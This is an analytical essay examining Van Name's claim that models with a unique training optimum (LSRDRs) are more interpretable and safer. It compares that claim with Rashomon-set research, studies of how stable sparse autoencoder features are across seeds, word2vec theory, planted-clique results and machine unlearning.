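When the xⱼ are single numbers, a short calculation, not one of Van Name's, explains what the model does, which a list of eigenvalues alone does not. Up to a constant, the A's are the identity and the three Pauli matrices (the standard 2×2 matrices for a spin along each axis) for each qubit. The sum Σx̄ⱼAⱼ therefore splits into one piece per qubit, a multiple cᵢ of the identity plus a combination of Pauli matrices with coefficient vector vᵢ. These pieces commute, so the spectral radius is at most the sum of all the |cᵢ| and |vᵢ|. If the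 sum of their squares is fixed, this bound is largest when all 2n of them are equal.

At that maximum, each piece has one eigenvalue 0 and one positive eigenvalue, the same for every qubit. The model has a fixed direction for each qubit, and its matrix counts how many qubits point in those directions. There are C(n, k) ways for k of them to do so, which is Van Name's pattern. The formula for 2×2 matrices is exactly what would result if the reduction kept one qubit whole and fixed a direction for each of the others. This match doesn't prove that training must end there.

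For tensors, Van Name has found an unexplained pattern. Van Name represents a tensor with three indices by a list of matrices, and after training, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is often zero for every matrix and every product of two matrices. More generally, the trace of a product tends to be zero unless the number of factors is a multiple of the number of indices. In the three-index case, matrices that map one group of coordinates to a second, the second to a third and the third back to the first would produce this pattern. Van Name says only that an explanation is probably within reach, and that the pattern doesn't always appear.

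The octonions are an eight-dimensional number system in which the length of a product is the product of the lengths. Van Name turns multiplication by each of eight perpendicular unit octonions into an 8×8 matrix and trains LSRDRs on the list. With real numbers, the experiments suggest that, apart from a technical condition on the dominant eigenvalue, the LSRDRs are exactly the lists Xⱼ = RAⱼS for which SR is an orthogonal projection, and that their fitness, without the constant factor for the A's, is √d. With complex numbers, Van Name gives the best fitness levels for d = 1 to 8, five in simple forms such as 2 + √8 and three only as decimals.

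### Where the clarity comes from

Several of these models are clear but not unique. In the octonion case, every d-dimensional subspace gives a projection with the same fitness, so the initialization determines which one the model ends up with. In the qubit case, every choice of directions is equally good. Van Name could fairly answer that rotating a qubit never changes the channel, so those models are equal up to symmetry.

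That answer isn't available for every example. A graph made of a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3 and a separate chain 4–5–6 has two local maxima that no symmetry relates, like the earlier lists with two separate blocks. With d = 3, keeping the triangle gives a similarity of 1, and keeping the chain gives about 0.84. Both results are easy to read because each is a list of three vertices. A unique maximum wouldn't make the model easier to read, but the reader could usefully conclude from it that the list is the *best* cluster and not just a good one.

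Van Name has also interpreted the product of a random search, which didn't involve a unique optimum. They used evolutionary computation to construct a matroid, an abstract structure that generalizes linear independence, on nine elements. They then applied an operation called rowmotion hundreds of times to reduce it to eight small sets that determine the original. Van Name calls this a "somewhat satisfactory" interpretation and warns that it doesn't carry over to deep neural networks. In another case without a unique optimum, the same method simplified a matroid that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had published in a 1975 paper on random matroids.

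Theorems about a model also don't require a unique optimum. For the simplest texts, there are many best MPO word embeddings, and Van Name's theorem describes all of them. In another post, Van Name proves that a certain quantity is smallest for unitary matrices, the infinite family of matrices that preserve lengths and angles. Van Name calls an objective "highly interpretable" when someone has a complete description of its optima, which seems a better criterion than having a single optimum.

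Van Name defends the third reason by appealing to the idea of a well-posed problem, which they define as one with a unique solution. The usual definition, from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, also requires that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the solution. In the example from principal component analysis, changing the variances from 4.01 and 4 to 4 and 4.01 turns the main direction by 90°. The answer is unique both times, but anyone who had based an explanation on the first would have to discard it.

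The simplicity of the inputs probably explains much of the clarity. Van Name says these algorithms behave well on the octonions "in part due to the mathematical nature of the octonions", and in part because of how well the octonions suit the similarity measure. *spectra of lsrdrs of the okubo algebra* likewise limits its conclusion to "mathematical data" that are compatible with the model. Even for this algebra, the lists of eigenvalues become more complicated as d grows, until some entries are roots of fourth-degree polynomials. A better test would be to train LSRDRs on messy data and ask people to predict what the models do. Another would be to compare objectives that are equally simple but differ in how many maxima they have.

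### Determined but unreadable

Many ordinary models have a unique optimum but are very hard to interpret. Logistic regression, for example, predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs. A standard penalty on the squares of the weights makes its loss function strictly convex, which guarantees a single best set of weights. But a model with a million inputs has a million weights, and few people could say what it does even after reading them all.

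Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training algorithm, for example because they can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Van Name's argument establishes at most algorithmic transparency. Lipton also says that a linear model with enough dimensions can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

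*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, still uses Lipton's three terms. But it defines algorithmic transparency as an open mathematical process from input to output and doesn't mention unique solutions.

An LSRDR is a mixed case by the standard of decomposability. In the graph example, each entry of P shows whether a particular vertex is included. In the earlier example of a thousand 100×100 matrices, R and S have 2,000 entries between them, and the theory doesn't assign a meaning to any individual entry.

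Van Name's case may be strongest if "signal" is taken literally, so that a unique result is evidence of interpretability. Van Name also argues that people can find global optima only for sufficiently easy objectives. If so, agreement between runs is a sign of an easy objective, and easy objectives tend to give models that people can analyze. This is plausible, and it would make repeated training a simple first check on a new method. But a designer can also get a unique optimum by adding a large enough penalty to the loss, as in logistic regression with a million inputs, without making the weights meaningful. Uniqueness would therefore be weaker evidence of interpretability the more designers aim for it directly.

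### Many good models instead of one

Work on inherently interpretable models usually defines interpretability by what people can understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey co-written by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, defines an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. For instance, a medical score might have to use only a few whole-number points. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats interpretability as relative to whoever has to understand the model, and calls the formal conditions for it an open question. Uniqueness, by contrast, depends on the objective and its data, not on who has to understand the model.

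This school also has a very different attitude to multiple solutions. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this helps interpretability, because if the good models fill a large enough region of the space of possible models, some of them are likely to be simple. For example, a complicated polynomial has smoother ones near it that make nearly the same predictions. Rudin counts a model as simple, roughly, if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

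*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds that having many good models lets users ask for fairness, or other properties they care about, without losing accuracy. The set of near-best models is called the Rashomon set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to list most of this set for decision trees, which classify cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's score is its number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf (end point), and the set contains every tree up to a chosen depth whose score is within a chosen margin of the best.

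With 20 yes-or-no features and a depth of 4, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees, and even finding the best one is NP-hard. PRAXIS therefore uses quick estimates to discard questions that can't lead to a good enough tree. In experiments, it regularly recovers almost the whole set of good enough trees, which users can then search for one that suits them.

Van Name wants one model and these researchers want a catalogue of models, but their views on chance are closer than they seem. The complete Rashomon set is also the same every time once the data, score and margin are fixed. A person can then choose a model from it for stated reasons, so the choice doesn't have to depend on a random seed.

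A unique optimum may also have a huge Rashomon set, the set of models that perform almost as well. If the variances along two principal axes are 4.01 and 4, every direction in their plane captures at least 99.7% as much variance as the best one. Reporting only the best direction hides how close the others are, and one of them may be easier to understand.

Rudin's argument works best for tables of noisy data, such as medical or credit records, where no model can predict very accurately. In vision and language, the input usually determines the right answer, and Rudin says that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there and that very complex neural networks dominate.

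Madsen and colleagues take a different approach for language models, letting the weights vary between training runs but fixing the concepts people use to interpret them. Their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, passes its predictions through a layer tied to a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can recognize, so each output is a sum of contributions from concepts plus an unexplained remainder. The definition of inherent interpretability they use has five conditions, including that the concept labels be accurate and that the concepts account for enough of the prediction, but it doesn't require a unique result. Two training runs could still assign different contributions to the same concept, but a reader could at least compare the runs concept by concept.

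## Are such models safer than neural networks, and what can they do?

One of Van Name's objections to neural networks is that training leaves too much randomness inside them. In January 2024, Van Name described an experiment in which they drew random pairs (a, b) of 32-bit strings and trained two neural networks on the same pairs to produce b from a. They compared the networks' internal layers using the similarity measure behind LSRDRs, and the layers scored lower than random vectors would have. Van Name concluded that trained networks are "way too messy" for anyone to understand well, and that people should use other systems instead.

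To compare the two networks, we feed each input to the first few layers of both, which gives two lists of vectors. We shift and rescale each list so that its mean is zero and its covariance matrix is the identity. Calling the resulting vectors xⱼ and yⱼ, we score the matrices xⱼxⱼ* against the matrices yⱼyⱼ*. The score is 1 if some invertible linear map, plus a shift, turns one network's vectors into the other's.

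Uneven vector lengths alone can push a score below the level of random vectors, so such a score is less damning than it sounds. By a short calculation (not Van Name's), two long, unrelated lists of Gaussian vectors with m coordinates score about 1/(m + 2), or 0.029 for m = 32. If a random half of the vectors in each list are replaced with zero and the rest are made √2 times as long, the lists are still unrelated, but the score drops to 0.015.

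Random data are also a weak test. Nothing in one random pair helps to predict another, so the networks can only memorize the pairs, which they can do in many ways. Pictures and text have regularities that both networks could learn. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Why do neural networks develop similar internal patterns*, found that networks trained on the same task do develop aligned internal representations. Alignment depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of examples, and it dips near the point where networks memorize their training data perfectly. Van Name's random pairs are all noise, which makes them about the least favorable data for agreement.

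Still, Van Name reports that their own linear models agree with each other on random data. The experiment therefore gives some support to the narrower claim that initialization affects a network's internals more than it affects an LSRDR when the data has no structure.

### How far do separate training runs agree?

Researchers have often found that trained networks have similar internal representations, and van Bree (2024), in *When neural network representations converge*, asks what this implies for theory. But two networks can be similar overall without having matching parts, and explaining a network usually requires looking at its parts.

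The most detailed recent evidence on parts concerns sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the numbers at some layer of a network as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will have a meaning, such as "legal citations". The autoencoder starts from random values, so its dictionary may depend on the seed even when the network under study stays fixed.

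Changing the random seed often greatly changes which features a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. With nine smaller autoencoders on another model, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A researcher who trains only one autoencoder will miss any such features that appear only under other seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the nonconvexity of the loss function, which gives it many local optima, and Van Name gives the same explanation.

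Later results are less bleak. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the ones that almost never reappeared did far less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. These unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments.

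The percentages depend heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time, about 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. In the same study, a single run was enough to predict fairly well which features were stable, so checking for seed dependence may not always require many runs.

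Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together occupy much the same subspace in every run. Only the autoencoder's axes within it change. LSRDRs behave similarly, in that the X's differ between runs but the projection P stays the same. But people label an autoencoder's axes, so a change of axes changes the explanation.

A convincing label is not good evidence that a feature is the right one, either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights still produced plausible automatic explanations. Van Name's worry about interpreting leftover randomness seems justified here, although much of the randomness comes from the interpretability tool.

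### A word embedding with a known answer

Some of the best evidence for Van Name's general idea comes from research on neural networks. Word2vec is a widely used method that gives each word a vector by training on which words appear near each other. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces word2vec's loss function with a polynomial approximation and simplifies the weights on different word pairs, which makes it possible to calculate where training ends.

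The answer depends on a matrix with one entry for each pair of words:

2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs at all. The entry is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they occur together three times as often as that. The best embedding in d dimensions consists of the matrix's top d eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. It is unique up to rotation if the dth eigenvalue is larger than the next one, and rotation doesn't change the angles between word vectors. Karkada and colleagues also derive, though not fully rigorously, that training from small random values reaches this solution.

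A pseudodeterministic model can come close to a standard one on a real language task. After training on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model scored 65.1% on a standard test of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Computing the eigenvectors directly, with no gradient training, gave 66.3% and took about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card.

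The model is only partly readable. Its first three directions correspond to biography, government and geography, but the words closest to the hundredth include "doctor", "bar", "disc" and "oregon". A model can be fully determined and still be hard to read, as logistic regression on a million inputs is.

One reason for the clean result is that Karkada and colleagues use a single matrix of word vectors where word2vec has two. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* explains that if a method fits only the product UV of two matrices, we can replace V by CV and U by UC⁻¹ for any invertible C without changing the fit. This changes the cosine similarities between words, so two equally good embeddings can get different scores on the same test. When one matrix fills both roles, the only remaining freedom is rotation, which leaves cosine similarities unchanged.

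### What Van Name's models can do

Van Name says they have trained pseudodeterministic word embeddings, multi-layer classifiers and models for measuring the security of block ciphers. They have not managed to make pseudodeterministic versions of convolutional networks (long the standard design for images), transformers (the design behind chatbots) or GANs (pairs of networks that learn to generate images by competing). In language, they can't yet go beyond word embeddings, which are only the first layer of a language model.

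Van Name reports that even word embeddings show diminishing returns from larger matrices, because training has difficulty using all the dimensions equally. Van Name suggests using quaternions to add parameters without this problem, but says this approach needs more experiments.

The original cryptographic task is also unfinished. Van Name writes that they lack the computing power for a full test of Circcash, which would require reducing matrices with 2³² − 1 rows (about 4.3 billion). Even a reduction to 10×10 matrices would need about 86 billion entries for R and S. The Advanced Encryption Standard has 128-bit blocks, so a matrix that shuffled all of them would have about 3 × 10³⁸ rows. Van Name says that models evaluating this cipher are "very easy to train", but those models must use a much smaller representation of it.

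One LessWrong commenter asked Van Name to compare their method with a transformer's embedding on performance and interpretability, and said even a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would be useful. Van Name answered that people should also compare neural networks with LSRDRs on tasks such as evaluating ciphers and solving NP-complete problems. Van Name also linked to their post on word embeddings, which contains a proof but no benchmark scores.

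It's reasonable to want tests that suit the method, but those tests should also produce numerical results. Van Name has posted videos of training runs, but there appear to be no published benchmark figures for LSRDRs, no public training code and no independent replications. Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, published both scores and code. According to the commenter, tensor networks, another kind of model built from products of arrays, roughly matched neural networks on a harder version of MNIST. A similar test of Van Name's classifiers seems feasible and would probably persuade outsiders more than another theorem would.

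### Finding cliques

Van Name says that LSRDRs can solve the clique problem "in the average case". This capability claim is the easiest to compare with known results, but "average" means little until we say which graphs we are averaging over.

The usual choice is a graph with n vertices in which a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* notes that the largest clique in such a graph has about 2 log₂ n vertices. For n = 10,000, that is about 27. A simple greedy search, which keeps adding vertices linked to all those already chosen, typically finds a clique about half that size. To make a test with a known answer, researchers "plant" a larger clique by picking k vertices and linking them all to each other.

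How hard it is to find the planted clique depends on k. Göbel, Ruff and Schiller (2025), in *Robust Algorithms for Finding Cliques in Random Intersection Graphs via Sum-of-Squares*, summarize what is known:

- When k is well above √(n log n), which is about 300 for n = 10,000, it is enough to take the vertices with the most links.
- Spectral methods, which use eigenvectors of the graph's matrix, and some related methods work down to a constant times √n, or roughly 100.
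- Below that, the clique is still unique as long as k is well above 2 log₂ n, but researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm can find it.

Counting links works because members of the clique have extra ones. With k = 600, each member has about 300 more links than expected, while the usual random spread is about 50, so almost all the vertices with the most links are in the clique.

An LSRDR has the right objective, since ρ(A|T) is d − 1 when the d chosen vertices form a clique and lower for any other set of d vertices, but training may not reach it. In graphs of 10,000 vertices, finding cliques of 600 would be no better than counting links. Finding cliques of 100 would match spectral methods, which is perhaps what one should expect from an algorithm built on the spectral radius. Reliably finding cliques of 40 would be a major discovery. Van Name's posts on the subject give no graph sizes,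 clique sizes or success rates, so it's impossible to say which of these results LSRDRs have achieved.

A harder test would let an adversary choose the links among the vertices outside the clique. *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (Guruswami and Wang, 2025) gives a fast algorithm that still works here when k is at least √(n log n). Counting links fails because the adversary can give outsiders more links than the members have. The adversary could also build a dense cluster outside the clique, and an LSRDR might well find that cluster instead. Van Name accepts that LSRDRs are a heuristic and will probably fail on exceptionally difficult graphs, which is sensible but much weaker than saying they "solve" the problem.

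### Is less performance a good trade?

When another commenter asked whether pseudodeterminism meant sacrificing something else, Van Name said yes, and that giving up performance for interpretability is "exactly what we want for AI safety". Van Name also argued that research on these models shouldn't increase AI risk much, since it makes models more interpretable without making them more capable.

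Van Name is also trying to make the models capable enough to catch up with neural networks. If this works, the models' weakness will no longer make them safe, and their safety will have to come from what people can learn by inspecting them.

Inspection helps only if someone acts on what they find, and a unique optimum doesn't make an objective good. Suppose a company trains a model to imitate its past hiring decisions, and those decisions were unfair to women. If the objective has a single optimum, every run will produce the same unfair model. Someone could notice the problem if the model is also readable, but uniqueness alone wouldn't reveal it. Agreement between runs might falsely reassure people. Disagreement between ordinary networks about an applicant is a useful warning that pseudodeterministic models would never provide.

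One clear safety benefit of uniqueness is that it makes audits easier. An auditor with the data could retrain the model and compare the result with the one the company uses. A mismatch would show that somebody had changed the data, the objective or the parameters. Fixing the seed allows a similar check, but the company can still try many seeds and pick one that suits it, a choice it doesn't have when the optimum is unique.

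### Unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data, such as private records or dangerous instructions. Retraining from scratch without the data does this exactly, but it is very expensive for large models. Van Name writes that models that always converge to the same optimum would solve, "or kind of" solve, the problem.

The core of this argument is right. If there is only one optimum, we can delete the unwanted data, continue training from the current parameters and end up where a fresh run without it would have. For example, fitting a single number to the data 1, 2 and 9 by least squares gives the mean, 4. Without the 9, the best value is 1.5. If each training step halves the remaining distance, twenty steps starting from 4 leave an error of only about 0.000002. Van Name worries that a partly retrained model might remember "just enough of the bad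 thing to do bad stuff", so the length of retraining matters.

The shortcut can fail if there is a second local maximum. In the earlier LSRDR example, A₁ = diag(2, 0) and A₂ = diag(0, 1), and the best solution is (1, 0). Suppose that deleting some data shrinks A₁ to diag(0.6, 0). The best solution is now (0, 1), with a similarity of 1, but (1, 0) is still a local maximum, with a similarity of 0.6. Continued training stays at (1, 0), so the deleted data still determines which coordinate the model keeps. About two thirds of fresh runs with real numbers would reach (0, 1) instead. Unlearning therefore needs a stronger guarantee than usual agreement between repeated runs.

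Even perfect retraining may not remove what people want removed. Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a passage may still predict it well, because it has learned from similar passages elsewhere. For example, a model retrained without one recipe for a poison could still learn the chemistry from other texts. The researchers also note that a perfect unlearning method should make the model worse at predicting a deleted passage only until it predicts the passage as well as a retrained model would, and that people normally don't know how well that is. Pseudodeterminism would at least make that level the same for every seed. I think unlearning is the most promising of the safety arguments, but mainly for privacy, where the aim is to remove the influence of particular records.

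### Narrow tools, layers and competition

Van Name suggests that if the models never match neural networks, they could still be used as narrow AI, meaning systems for one task, or as layers in larger systems. Van Name expects that more narrow AI would "(slightly)" reduce the need for general AI, and that pseudodeterministic components could improve the interpretability of general AI "a little bit".

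That seems about right. A tool that only evaluates ciphers is unlikely to be dangerous in the ways that worry AI safety researchers, but a small neural network doing the same job would be about as harmless. As for using such models as layers, the word embedding in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, accounts for only about 0.6 billion of its 175 billion parameters. Even if the embedding were perfectly understood, more than 99% of the model would be no better understood than before. The designers would also have to freeze the embedding while training the other layers, or it would come to depend on the random seed as they do.

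Getting anyone to switch is the harder problem. Van Name concedes that pseudodeterministic AI would probably require people to "rebuild AI from the very beginning", and that they are not sure it will all work. They also cite a lack of funding and attention. They don't expect worldwide rules against unaligned systems, so they hope AI developers will voluntarily choose spectral methods as these improve enough to compete with neural networks or at least make up for some of their weaknesses. Most of the safety benefit under this plan depends on recovering the performance that Van Name is willing to sacrifice.
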